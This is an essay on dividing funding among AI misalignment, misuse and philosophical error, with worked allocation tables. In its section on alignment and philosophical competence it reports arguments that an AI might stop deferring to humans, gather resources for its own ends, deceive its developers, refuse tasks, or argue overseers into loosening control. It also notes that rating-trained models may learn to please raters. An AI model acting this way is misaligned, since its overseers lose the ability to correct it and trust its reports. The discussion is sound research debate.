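A question is most urgent when people must decide it before AI can help, can't reverse the decision, and can't postpone it without much loss. If it's uncertain whether these conditions hold, their probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the decision comes before AI can help. If it does, there is a 50% chance that people can't reverse it, and if they can't, there is a 40% chance that they also can't postpone it without much loss. The chance that all three conditions hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%, so the question's urgency is discounted by 90%.

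A question can safely wait for better AI only if we can trust both the AI's motives and its philosophical judgment, because an obedient assistant can still argue badly.

| Question | Decision before AI help? | Reversible? | Cheap to postpone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values given to current models | Yes | Mostly, while companies can retrain | No |
| Legal status of digital minds | Probably | Basic protections yes, voting rights hardly | Only if companies delay building such minds |
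| Rights over space resources | Yes for the first rules | Hardly, once someone controls the resources | Yes for humanity, no for a country in a race |
| Infinite ethics | Rarely | Depends on the decision | Usually |

Companies can't postpone giving values to their models. A model has to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion or wants help with a lie, and a company that avoids the issue still shapes the response through its training data. The company can retrain the model later, so most mistakes are reversible. But its choice of values may set precedents for more powerful systems, and will be much harder to undo if those systems can resist retraining. Research on which values to give models is therefore urgent, but a final theory of ethics can wait. It would already help to find values that work tolerably well under several theories and leave people free to change them.

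Some decisions about the legal status of digital minds are easier to undo than others. A law against needlessly causing distress to an AI does little harm if the AI turns out to feel nothing, and a later government can repeal it. Voting rights are much harder to take back. If there were 800 billion digital minds and 8 billion humans, humans would have about 1% of the votes and couldn't repeal those rights without the digital minds' support. Denying these minds any protection is also risky, since a later change in the law wouldn't undo any suffering. Society could postpone the problem by not creating minds that might be conscious, but companies with valuable products would resist. Research on basic protections and on how to recognize suffering is more urgent than a complete theory of political rights.

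Humanity can wait to decide on the final division of distant galaxies, because galaxies last so long that it would lose very little by the delay. But a country in a space race may lose a great deal by waiting. A Forethought podcast on competition in space lists several advantages of moving first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. The guests also consider how these advantages could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race happens.

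People are already debating who can own asteroids, and the answers could become precedents for much larger claims. The most useful early work might be on temporary rules that stop anyone from taking permanent control while the larger questions are open. MacAskill and Trammell point out that so few people care about resources beyond the solar system that sensible proposals might meet little resistance. They also warn that it is hard to predict how early action will affect problems that arise later. A temporary rule could become permanent if the countries it favors refuse to replace it.

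Infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes when the universe may contain infinitely many people, can mostly wait. If infinitely many people are happy, making one more person happy doesn't increase the total, so a theory that ranks outcomes only by total happiness implies that helping someone makes no difference. The problem is deep, but a government deciding whether to protect digital minds doesn't need to solve it first. It would become urgent if someone planned to put a powerful AI in charge of maximizing total value, since the AI might sacrifice everything else for a tiny chance of an infinite payoff. Not building such an AI seems easier than solving infinite ethics in time.

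### Handing the questions to AI

People who wait for AI help can either keep the final decision or hand it to AI. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Moorhouse discussed the second option with Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Adelstein thinks handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He believes locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and letting society drift would be barely better. He proposes instead building AIs that people trust to do reflective moral philosophy.

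This handoff could happen in several ways. Voters might elect an AI, or digital minds might gain political rights and outvote humans. People might lose control gradually as they rely on AI for more and more decisions. In that last case, there may never be a vote or any other clear deadline for settling the philosophical questions, so a funder can't count on one.

Adelstein and Moorhouse discuss whether humans should be able to take back control after handing it to AI, or should bind themselves in advance so that they can't. A reversible handoff lets people correct an AI that has adopted a false theory, but it also lets them overrule an AI whose theory is true but sounds strange to them. An irreversible handoff prevents the latter mistake but leaves people unable to correct an AI that is wrong.

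A numerical example suggests that people should be slow to make a handoff permanent. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of following a false theory that destroys the value of the future, and ten more years of testing would reduce that to 10%. A permanent handoff today has an 80% chance of success. Waiting has a 90% chance if nothing else goes wrong in those ten years, so it is better as long as the extra risk of another catastrophe is below about 11%. The delay itself is negligible compared with a future of a billion years. A war or a dangerous race between countries could raise the risk above 11%.

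People would also have to decide whether to ask the AI to aim for what is objectively good or for what humans would want if they reflected carefully. Adelstein leans toward the first but expects the two to converge eventually. If they don't, the choice could determine what happens to most of the universe. Asking the AI to choose wouldn't avoid the problem, because its advice would depend on the standard it already follows. So even a funder who wants to leave nearly all philosophy to AI has reason to support work on what to ask the AI to do.

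### How timelines change the answer

MacAskill and Trammell would like a new field to have three years before AGI. For a project that starts in late 2026, those years end in late 2029. If AGI comes sooner, the researchers may still be hiring when companies and governments make the decisions that the project was meant to influence.

But short timelines also mean lock-in would come sooner, which makes early answers more valuable. And if AGI is decades away, a funder can wait to start. These effects work in opposite directions, as the invented numbers here illustrate.

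| Years until AGI | Chance that work started now is ready in time | Chance that starting later would be too late | Chance that starting now makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 20 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Starting now matters more if AGI is five years away than if it is twenty or two years away. Shortening the time to AGI from twenty years to five nearly quadruples the chance that starting now makes the difference, but shortening it further to two years cuts that chance by three quarters. A funder who hears only that timelines have shortened therefore can't tell whether to spend more or less on philosophical error.

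The speed of progress after AGI also affects what can wait. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that in most of the scenarios he expects, AI becomes superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading through society. In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Chess and Go followed this pattern. AI that improves itself could further shorten the time between human-level and superhuman AI, while shortages of computing power or limits of current methods could lengthen it.

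If Alexander is right, AI that could do excellent philosophy may exist while most courts and legislatures are still learning to use much weaker systems. In that case, the urgency test should use the date when decision-makers trust and use this AI, which could be years after a company first has it. A legislature could therefore have to make decisions without that help for longer than a forecast of AGI suggests.

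Some current work could shorten that period. In the Forethought podcast episode *AI for civilizational sanity*, Rose Hadshar discusses whether language models are now good enough for tools that improve public debate, for example by tracking how reliable a source has been. The long-term idea is to turn individual tools into infrastructure that supports better decisions everywhere. The episode also covers the risk that coordination tools could help people collude.

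These tools suit short timelines better than a new academic discipline does, because people could start using them within months. Advising companies on the values they are writing for their next models also has a quick effect, as does drafting temporary rules that governments can adopt in a hurry. A funder who expects AGI to take ten years or more can spend a larger share on training researchers and on questions that take a decade to study.

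## Checking how work on one risk affects the others

A funder who scores misalignment, misuse and philosophical error separately assumes that work on one leaves the others unchanged, which is often false. Suppose the chance of survival, S, is 80%, and a surviving civilization keeps half of the future's value despite its philosophical errors, so P is 0.5. If we ignore all other losses, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A delay in AI development that raises S to 82% and P to 0.52 increases this to 42.6%, a gain of 2.6 percentage points. A funder who counted only the effect on misalignment would credit the delay with 1 point, or with 1.6 if they counted only the effect on philosophical error.

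Scoring a grant separately on each risk can also hide harm. The grant may look excellent as alignment work because the damage it does appears only in its scores for misuse or philosophical error.

### Where the work helps

Alignment makes philosophy more valuable, because a civilization that has lost control of its AI can't act on what its philosophers have discovered. Raising P from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of a good outcome by 8 percentage points if the chance of survival is 80%, but by only 4 points if it is 40%. A pessimist about alignment should therefore value philosophy less, unless it also helps with alignment or improves the values of an AI that might take over.

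Some work on philosophical error does help with alignment. Dale and Saad suggest using evolutionary arguments against human moral beliefs as test cases. An approach to alignment that can't handle these arguments isn't a complete solution. If such an argument misaligns a system, other things probably could too, including other arguments for drastic changes in values.

Preventing power grabs helps reduce philosophical error by keeping more people in the deliberation. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance of finding the right answer to some moral question. If ten groups each have the same chance and think independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them finds it. The others could then learn from that group or trade with it, while a dictator would have nobody to learn from. This benefit is smaller if all ten groups rely on the same AI adviser.

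Slower AI development gives people more time to work on all three problems. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai says at least one of the dangers other than AI takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. For example, solving AI welfare may require a good understanding of consciousness. Defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades, judging by the slow progress in metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He also suspects that an economy run by AGI may naturally concentrate power, in which case there may be no good solution and a pause might only postpone the problem.

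A pause is also hard to maintain when developers compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. If real companies behave like this, being able to verify what rivals can do would help with all three problems. But alignment work that lowers the risk could also restart a race, leaving less time for philosophy.

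### When alignment makes other risks worse

Alignment can make misuse easier, because a general who plans a coup needs AI that obeys him. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If a technique cuts the existential risk from misalignment from 14 to 7 percentage points but raises the risk from misuse from 6 to 10, the total falls by 3 points rather than 7.

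They think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid this tradeoff. To reduce misuse risk, they recommend making models more robust, using control methods that limit the harm an AI can do, and above all improving governance.

Dai also argues, in *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* (2025), that an AI that reasons well about philosophy may see reasons not to defer to humans. Metaethics, the study of what values are and whether any are objectively correct, is unsolved, so a competent AI should be uncertain about it. On several plausible views, serving humans could be wrong. If there is an objective morality, the AI should probably follow it when it conflicts with what humans want. If an agent's real values are instead the ones it would hold after ideal reflection, the AI has its own real values and can't be sure they match any human's.

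Dai thinks a competent person who is very uncertain about morality should accumulate generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes in the meantime, and decide how to use the resources after solving moral philosophy. An equally competent AI would seem to have reason to do the same for itself. Its owners could find it much like the misaligned AI they feared, since it would be gathering resources for purposes they didn't choose. Corrigibility has a similar problem, because a corrigible AI would often have to accept corrections from people who are wrong about very important matters.

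Alignment training might hide this conflict without resolving it. A company that rewards a model for being aligned may also discourage it from asking whether it should be aligned. The model might become convinced that there is no objective morality, because that makes it easier to be sure that serving humans isn't wrong. It might admit uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might recognize the problem, remain uncertain, and deceive the company about it.

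The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives, which Dai expects to remain true for the foreseeable future. On the EA Forum, one reader of *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* objected that the argument may also rely on treating AI systems as natural agents, which do their own philosophy and act on it. Developers might be able to separate these functions. One system could do philosophical research without seeing itself as an agent that has to act on the results. Another could use the research to plan on behalf of a person or institution, and others could be tools that follow instructions. The reader wasn't sure whether some version of the conflict would remain.

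Separating the functions would probably remove much of the danger, because the system that finds a reason not to serve humans wouldn't be the one serving them. People would then have to decide what to do about an unwelcome conclusion. But the separation may be hard to maintain. A planning system needs some philosophical skill to tell good research from bad, and customers may prefer one system that does everything.

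Another critic replied that a corrigible AI could value a particular relationship with the person it serves as an end in itself. As the AI became more competent, it would get better at maintaining that relationship, even if this sometimes meant doing something foolish. Dai answered that a philosophically competent AI would be uncertain about all its ultimate values, including this one. The critic thought Dai's answer confused what an agent values now with what is ultimately good, since an AI could be very unsure what is objectively good and still value being open to correction.

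This shows that corrigibility and moral uncertainty can coexist, but not that they will continue to. Philosophical arguments sometimes persuade people to give up eating meat, even though they enjoyed it and had never questioned it. An AI might give up deferring to humans in the same way. The critic would still consider it a huge win if the first AGI declined a request because it was unsure the request was right, as long as it didn't go on to ruin everything. Safety therefore depends mostly on whether an AI's doubts lead it to refuse tasks or to take control.

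Dai was unsure how much weight to give his argument. Researchers could test part of it by measuring how well a model judges philosophical arguments before and after alignment training. If the training distorts the model's reasoning, its judgment should get worse, especially on questions about what an AI owes to humans.

Training a model to be better at philosophy also has risks. The person who asked Claude for impossibility proofs in 2026 worries that such training could make models better at persuading people of false positions. It could also make misalignment harder to catch. For example, a misaligned AI might give its overseers a sophisticated argument for loosening their control, and they might be unable to spot the flaw.

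Dai has suggested training a model purely to persuade, then subtracting the resulting changes from the model meant to do philosophy, in the hope of removing techniques that persuade without being valid reasoning. But good arguments also persuade people, so the subtraction might remove some of the model's philosophical skill too.

### Legible and illegible problems

Another of Dai's arguments applies to safety work in general. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognize and understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while the problem seems unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well release the AI or allow its release anyway. Dai divides problems into these two categories but says legibility is a matter of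 degree.

His examples of legible problems include models that say they want humanity to go extinct and models that help terrorists build biological weapons. Most AI companies would fix these before releasing a model. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he says the philosophical competence of AI still seems largely illegible, and therefore neglected.

If leaders delay releasing AI only until the legible problems, the ones they recognize, are solved, then solving those problems sooner leads to an earlier release and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai infers that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. But once they recognize the problem, working directly on a solution can become harmful if other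 problems are still illegible.

Suppose a grant would let researchers make AI reasonably safe in four years instead of ten, with a 90% chance of survival when companies release it. Suppose P, the share of value kept despite philosophical error, is 0.5 if they release it in year four and 0.6 if they release it in year ten, because philosophers would have had longer to work. If the AI isn't reasonably safe by year four, leaders might release it anyway or wait.

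| | Release | S | P | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the grant | Year 4 | 90% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Without it, if leaders release anyway | Year 4 | 80% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Without it, if leaders wait | Year 10 | 90% | 0.6 | 54% |

If leaders would release the AI anyway, the grant gains 5 points. If they would wait, it loses 9 points, because the chance of survival is 90% either way and the grant leaves philosophers with six fewer years. The grant does harm on balance if the chance that leaders would wait is above about 36%.

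Waiting may also add risks that the table leaves out. If the six extra years carried a 17% risk of some other catastrophe that destroyed the future's value, waiting would be no better than making the grant. A less careful developer might also release a dangerous system during that time.

### Whether leaders would wait

Many readers of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would delay deployment even for legible problems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competitive pressure would make leaders deploy an AI even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

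*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to this concern about competition. Participants raced in pairs and could choose safe or unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more right away and moved them ahead faster, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. This is limited evidence about company leaders, who face much larger stakes and more scrutiny. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a serious incident can hold back even a leading company for a time.

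Dai replied that his argument still works if we replace "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to delay release". That seems right, but it means the argument may apply to much less alignment work than it first appeared to. News that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment had prompted Dai's post. One reader thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because of a poor model spec, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The reader argued that without Carlsmith's work on the spec, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse spec, which would increase the risk of takeover and make the future worse if there was no takeover.

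The same reader argued that the best time to work on a problem is probably when it is most legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments and test solutions. Dai's claim that illegible problems are more valuable to work on assumes that they are as tractable as legible ones, which often won't be true.

Work on a legible problem may also be necessary for solving a less legible one. Dai attributes a version of this argument to Christiano. For example, training today's models on human ratings might teach researchers how to align models whose work people can't judge. Dai would ask whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

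Alignment researcher John Wentworth is less worried that work on legible problems will bring release forward than that it will make illegible problems worse. His main example is also training on human ratings. A model trained this way may learn to please its raters, which would make its remaining faults harder to notice.

Work on a legible problem can strengthen the case for delay. One reader pointed out that if researchers keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, their results support more cautious policies. It also isn't always clear which problems are legible. Many alignment researchers may believe they work on problems that executives don't yet understand, and if they are right, Dai's argument would favor their work.

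A funder therefore has reason to examine individual alignment grants, but not to avoid alignment altogether. The main question is whether companies would hold back their AI without the result the grant is meant to produce. Explaining neglected problems to leaders looks useful in either case, since leaders may later ask AI to work on those problems. But some problems are obscure because they aren't important, and one reader feared that Dai's advice would draw scarce talent toward them.

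Dai was struck that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument in two or three decades of serious discussion of existential risk from AI. Another reader thought a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris already contained its core logic. Because other considerations may also have been missed, Dai wants to stop AI development first and then look for them patiently. He expects a halt to have fewer unforeseen effects than going ahead, because it would change the world less. That is plausible for a short halt, but the effects of enforcing one worldwide for decades could also be hard to predict.

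### False confidence from partial progress

Dai has a related worry that modest progress could make AI seem better at philosophy without making it good enough. Many more people might then trust it, and it could be hard to persuade them to stop. When he raised this, he thought almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy because it was so bad at it.

Suppose officials follow a model's advice on 10% of the moral questions they face, and the model is wrong half the time. They decide the rest themselves and are wrong 20% of the time, so they get 23% of all the questions wrong. A new model is wrong only 30% of the time, but it sounds so convincing that they follow it on 60% of the questions. They now get 26% wrong, even though the new model is more accurate.

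If the officials' own judgment were wrong 40% of the time, the same change would reduce their error rate from 41% to 34%. Relying on a flawed model can be an improvement if the people who would otherwise decide are wrong more often. But nobody has a set of correct answers that would show whether they are.

New funding could create false confidence too. Dai worries that a movement to solve AI welfare, concentration of power and manipulation would become overconfident unless it acknowledged early that these problems may not be solvable in time without a long pause in AI development. Companies could then cite the movement as a reason not to pause, even if it had solved nothing. A funder can reduce this risk by asking grantees to publish what their work doesn't yet justify. For example, a team that builds a test of philosophical reasoning could report which kinds of questions models still get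 badly wrong. It could also warn governments not to treat a high overall score as a reason to let a model decide which digital minds have rights.

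## Dividing money and people among the three

A funder can combine its estimates of loss, tractability and current effort to set a budget. The calculation gives both how the whole field should divide its resources in the long run and where the next dollar should go. These two results are easy to confuse.

### The rule for shares

With logarithmic returns, one more person does less good in a larger field:

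Good done by one more person ∝ loss × tractability / people already at work

Loss is what we would gain by solving the whole problem, and tractability is the share of it that each doubling of resources solves.

If one more person would do more good on problem A than on problem B, the field can do better by moving someone from B to A. The division is best when no such move helps, so the formula must give the same result for every problem. The number of people on each problem is then proportional to its loss times its tractability.

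If two equally tractable problems have losses of 6 and 2, a field of 400 people should split 300 to 100. If the actual split is 390 to 10, one more person does 13 times as much good on the second problem as on the first. That advantage shrinks as people join the second problem. The current split determines where the next person should go, but it doesn't change the three-to-one target.

To compare the three failures, we need to measure their losses on the same scale. Let x be the chance of avoiding a failure. The loss is the proportion by which the expected value of the future would increase if that chance rose to 1, which is (1 − x)/x. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, eliminating it would double the expected value, so the loss would be 1. For philosophical error, x can also be the share of value that a surviving civilization keeps despite its mistakes.

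### A worked allocation

This allocation is an illustration, not a recommended budget. It uses Christiano's 2023 guesses as rough stand-ins, with 22% for misalignment, 9% for misuse and 15% for philosophical error. The 15% is the weakest stand-in. The table treats misalignment and misuse as equally tractable and philosophical error as a tenth as tractable, which is the optimistic end of MacAskill and Trammell's range for flourishing.

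| | Misalignment | Misuse | Philosophical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 22% | 9% | 15% |
| Loss, (1 − x)/x | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Relative tractability | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Loss × tractability | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Best long-run share | 71% | 25% | 4% |

Each share is the product in the row above it divided by the sum of the three products, which is about 0.40. Since Christiano's outcomes are mutually exclusive, we could also use his percentages directly as the losses. That would raise philosophical error's share only from 4.4% to 4.6%.

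The other inputs matter much more. The next table keeps misalignment and misuse as they are and changes the two estimates for philosophical error.

| Value lost to philosophical error | Share if ten times less tractable | Share if a hundred times less tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 3% |

The share for philosophical error depends most on the size of the loss. Raising the loss from 1% to 50% increases the share nearly eightyfold, while moving across MacAskill and Trammell's full range for tractability changes it by a factor of about ten. Tractability would matter almost as much if the range also included the possibility that philosophical work is as tractable as alignment, since the share at a 15% loss would then be 32%. Research on how many philosophical mistakes could each greatly reduce the future's value would therefore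 be unusually useful to funders, even if it answered none of the underlying questions.

A funder can weight all eight cells equally instead of picking one. The average loss is then about 18% of the future's value, and the average tractability is 0.055 of that for alignment. This makes the best share for philosophical work about 3%, which is higher than in six of the eight cells because the cells where such work does the most good raise the average most.

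### Where the next dollar goes

AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, by McAleese's count, and Forethought and similar groups had up to 18. If those 18 are the people working on philosophical error, they make up 1.6% of the total.

In the main example, a field with 1,100 people on safety should have about 51 on philosophical error. At current staffing, one more person would do 2.8 times as much good on philosophical error as on safety. If philosophical work is a hundred times less tractable, the target is 5 people, which the field already exceeds, and the next person does 3.5 times as much good on safety. If errors reduce total value by half and the work is ten times less tractable, the target is 289 people, and the next person does 16 times as much good on philosophical error.

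These results depend on who counts as working on philosophical error. If we include the several dozen people who study AI consciousness and welfare, the field might already have about 50 people, almost exactly the target in the main example. The field looks far too small if we count only people who work on metaphilosophy, but then we also have to narrow the loss to the part that metaphilosophy addresses.

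McAleese's count also combines misalignment with misuse, which many people outside AI safety work on too. If misuse already has more than its share, the next person should choose between misalignment and philosophical error. In the main example, the best split between those two is sixteen people on misalignment for each person on philosophical error. With 18 people on philosophical error, the next person should join them if more than 288 people work on misalignment, which is probably true.

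How a funder should spend new money depends heavily on how far the current division is from the target. Suppose the funder can pay for 100 more people. The next table shows the gain under each assumption, as a percentage of the future's current expected value, if doubling safety work solves 10% of the problem it addresses.

| Assumption about philosophical error | None of the 100 work on it | 36 work on it | All 100 work on it |
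|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of value lost, ten times less tractable | 0.48% | 0.59% | 0.48% |
| 15% of value lost, a hundred times less tractable | 0.48% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| 50% of value lost, ten times less tractable | 0.48% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

In the first row, adding 36 people brings the philosophical field to 54 out of 1,218, which is its target share. More than a third of the new positions therefore go to a problem that should get only 4% of the total. A funder aiming for the 3% average would add 19 people instead.

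If the second row is right, hiring the 36 gives up almost a third of the possible gain. But if the third row is right, hiring none of them gives up three quarters of what the 36 would have achieved. That is a reason to put some people on the problem before anyone knows which row is right.

The calculation leaves out how work on one risk affects the others. Growing from 18 people to 54 would also take time, because such a small field has few experienced people to supervise newcomers.

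### How others have decided

Forethought's supplement concludes that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to survival. Multiplying MacAskill and Trammell's figures for scale, neglectedness and tractability gives flourishing an advantage of 10 to 1,000 times. These figures are rough, so the supplement's much more cautious conclusion seems wiser.

They also recommend a portfolio with significant work on both, which fits the rule for shares. In MacAskill's illustration, the loss from poor flourishing is 36 times the loss from existential catastrophe. The best share for work on flourishing, which includes more than philosophy, is then 78% if that work is a tenth as tractable as work on preventing catastrophe, and 26% if it is a hundredth as tractable.

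Another of their arguments doesn't depend on estimates. The value of the future is the product of survival and flourishing, and the action that most increases one factor is seldom the one that most increases the product. It would therefore be surprising if the best plan were to maximize survival and ignore flourishing. But this argument doesn't determine how much a funder should spend on each.

One participant in the 2026 discussion of Dai's approach wanted a much smaller commitment, with metaphilosophy included in the portfolio as a hedge. An opposing critic thought Forethought was already doing something like metaphilosophy, which the participant denied. The critic favored focusing on politics if alignment is hard, and on a mixture of politics and philosophy if it is easy.

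The participant's argument is enough to justify hiring the first researcher. One person is about 0.09% of a field of 1,100, which is less than the best share in seven of the eight cases above. But a funder still needs to estimate loss and tractability to decide when to stop hiring.

### The debate week vote

The EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week, in March 2025, was the largest attempt to survey people interested in this question. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. Readers placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could attach a comment. *Best of*, the page that closed the week, shows the final vote as an image, without an average or a count.

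Even a precise result would not compare support for alignment with support for philosophy. A footnote defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would survive if an AI killed every human and then built its own civilization. Preventing that takeover therefore counted as improving the future, which was also the side of the vote that included philosophical research.

Someone who thought alignment was by far the most important problem could therefore vote against prioritizing extinction risk, while someone with the same view who ignored the footnote could vote for it. Cotton-Barratt came close to the first position. He thought existential risk from AI deserved most of the attention, but that reducing it was almost entirely a matter of making surviving futures better. Literal extinction, as the footnote defined it, seemed to him mostly a risk from future war. William Kiely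 also noticed that the footnote changed the statement's meaning, but he ignored it and voted in fairly strong agreement.

During the week, Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then need to agree on what has moral value before they could agree on what extinction means. It was also unclear what to do if a small part of the AI system had some value.

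Cotton-Barratt preferred to use four activities that MacAskill had distinguished. He would have put ensuring that there is any future at all and making human control more likely on one side, and making human-controlled futures better and making AI-controlled futures better on the other. Most alignment work would then fall on the first side and most work on philosophical error on the second, although improving human-controlled futures includes much besides philosophy.

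The comments are more useful than the vote. Several people favored reducing extinction risk because they thought it was more tractable. Buck Shlegeris thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett was unconvinced that people could do much to improve the long-term future, and was uneasy about trying, since he would probably object today to visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago. On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that people in general have reason to worry about extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. When another reader pointed out that nearly every political movement tries to improve the future, Shiller answered that far fewer people plan for a time when AGI is commonplace.

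Many voters also started from very different estimates of risk. In the *Discussion Thread*, one put the chance of doom over twenty years at about 0.5%, while another thought extinction within five years was more likely than not unless people intervened. By the measure of loss used here, a 50% risk counts as about 200 times as large as a 0.5% risk. The second voter suggested a short survey of such background assumptions, which would have made the votes much easier to interpret.

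Cameron Holmes compared alignment to an exam. Enough right answers to the core questions earn a pass, which means that AI doesn't quickly kill everyone, but a flourishing future also requires right answers to the extra-credit questions. He thought it might make sense to spend 5 to 20% of the effort on the extra credit, compared with perhaps 1 to 5% now. Greg Colbourn replied that those questions are part of the main test, because getting them wrong would still kill everyone, only more slowly. Holmes's range is close to the 4 to 21% in the worked allocation, but his extra credit includes humans gradually losing power to AI, so the similarity is weak support for either range.

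A later debate came closer to the distinction between alignment and philosophical error. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) planned a debate week in March 2026 on whether a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. One draft of the debate statement was about whether even aligned superintelligence would be bad for animals without extra work on their behalf. If so, alignment leaves a major error about which minds count uncorrected. One commenter, who cared more about hearing new arguments than measuring the community's opinion, worried that people would defend views they already held if the statement was too close to their actual decisions.

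### How the answer changes with the decision-maker

The long-run shares apply to everyone's resources combined, so nobody should simply copy them into their own budget.

A large funder can by itself change how the whole field divides its money and people. Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, and 4.4% of that is about $80 million, or more than $4 million for each of the 18 people now in the second-boundary count. A field that small couldn't spend that much well. If each person cost $300,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, 36 more people would cost about $11 million a year. The funder could approve that in stages and stop if the early work produced nothing useful. It might have to spend far more than 4% of its own budget on philosophical error if other funders ignore the problem.

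A small donor has no such reason to diversify. A gift of $10,000 barely changes the value of the next dollar anywhere, so the donor should give all of it to the best opportunity available. Forethought adds that private money is especially valuable for work on flourishing, because much of that work is in areas Coefficient Giving would not want to fund.

An AI company should put most of its safety staff on misalignment and misuse, since its own systems create these risks and outsiders have limited access to them. But it also decides what values its models have and how to train their philosophical reasoning, and outsiders can't make those decisions for it. The four companies in Glass.ai's count had 373 safety staff. A share of 4.4% would be 16 or 17 people, or about four per company. Four people could have a lot of influence if they took part in decisions about a widely used model. However,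 a company that sells AI labor benefits financially if AIs have no rights, so it is a poor judge of their moral status. Independent researchers should study that question, with access to the company's models.

A government has a strong reason to give more weight to survival, because a catastrophe would kill the citizens it is supposed to protect. If it counts the losses from misalignment and misuse double, the share for philosophical error in the main example falls from 4.4% to 2.3%. But money is a poor measure of what a government contributes, since much of the work on flourishing needs regulation. For example, only a government can pass a law that keeps a decision about digital minds reversible, and that law may cost almost nothing to administer.

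For a single researcher, personal fit can easily outweigh the difference between the problems. The debate week's statement excluded this factor because it was about the next "indifferent" talented person, someone equally suited to both kinds of work, which few people are. In the main example, one more person does 2.8 times as much good on philosophical error as on safety, so a researcher should choose safety only if they would be more than 2.8 times as productive there. If philosophical work is a hundred times less tractable, they would have to be more than 3.5 times as productive at it to choose it.

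MacAskill and Trammell expect personal fit to decide many career choices. According to Forethought, work on better futures suits people who have broad research knowledge, are comfortable in a messy field with no agreed method, and can move quickly between theory and concrete problems. It also helps to take unusual ethical ideas seriously and to understand how an intelligence explosion might unfold. A specialist who does best with clear problems and quick feedback would probably accomplish more in alignment or security.

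Even people with the right skills may find it hard to contribute yet. MacAskill and Trammell think the most important work now is to make the area more tractable, either by doing basic research on which strategies are promising or by founding organizations with the right goals. They advise many others to build up skills or savings until there are more opportunities. That advice is riskier for someone who expects AGI within a few years, since the opportunities might come too late to matter.

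### Common mistakes

The mistake that misallocates the most resources is to blame philosophical error for all the flourishing we might lose. Proposals that make it usually cite a ratio such as 36 and then request money for metaphilosophy alone. If philosophical error caused the whole gap between an F of 10% and a perfect future, its loss would be 9. Work on it should then get 70% of all resources if it is a tenth as tractable as safety work, compared with 21% if philosophical error destroys half of all value and 4% in the main example. A funder can check for this mistake by asking which losses, such as those from coups, would remain if everyone had correct philosophical beliefs.

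Another mistake is to judge the next grant by the average one. Even if philosophers have settled little in centuries and safety research has accomplished more per person, that doesn't show what one more person would add to either field. The best work can be just as misleading a guide. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* was optimistic about the very best research on improving the future but expected most additional work to be confused or doomed. If so, a funder should back a few specific projects rather than pay for general growth.

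A funder also confuses averages with margins if it divides every new grant by the long-run shares. Dividing 100 new positions this way would give philosophical error 4 of them, for a gain of 0.51%. Giving it 36 would raise the gain to 0.59%, about 15% more. A funder makes the opposite mistake if it concludes that philosophy should become the larger field because the next philosopher does 2.8 times as much good. In the main example, that advantage is gone once philosophy reaches 51 people.

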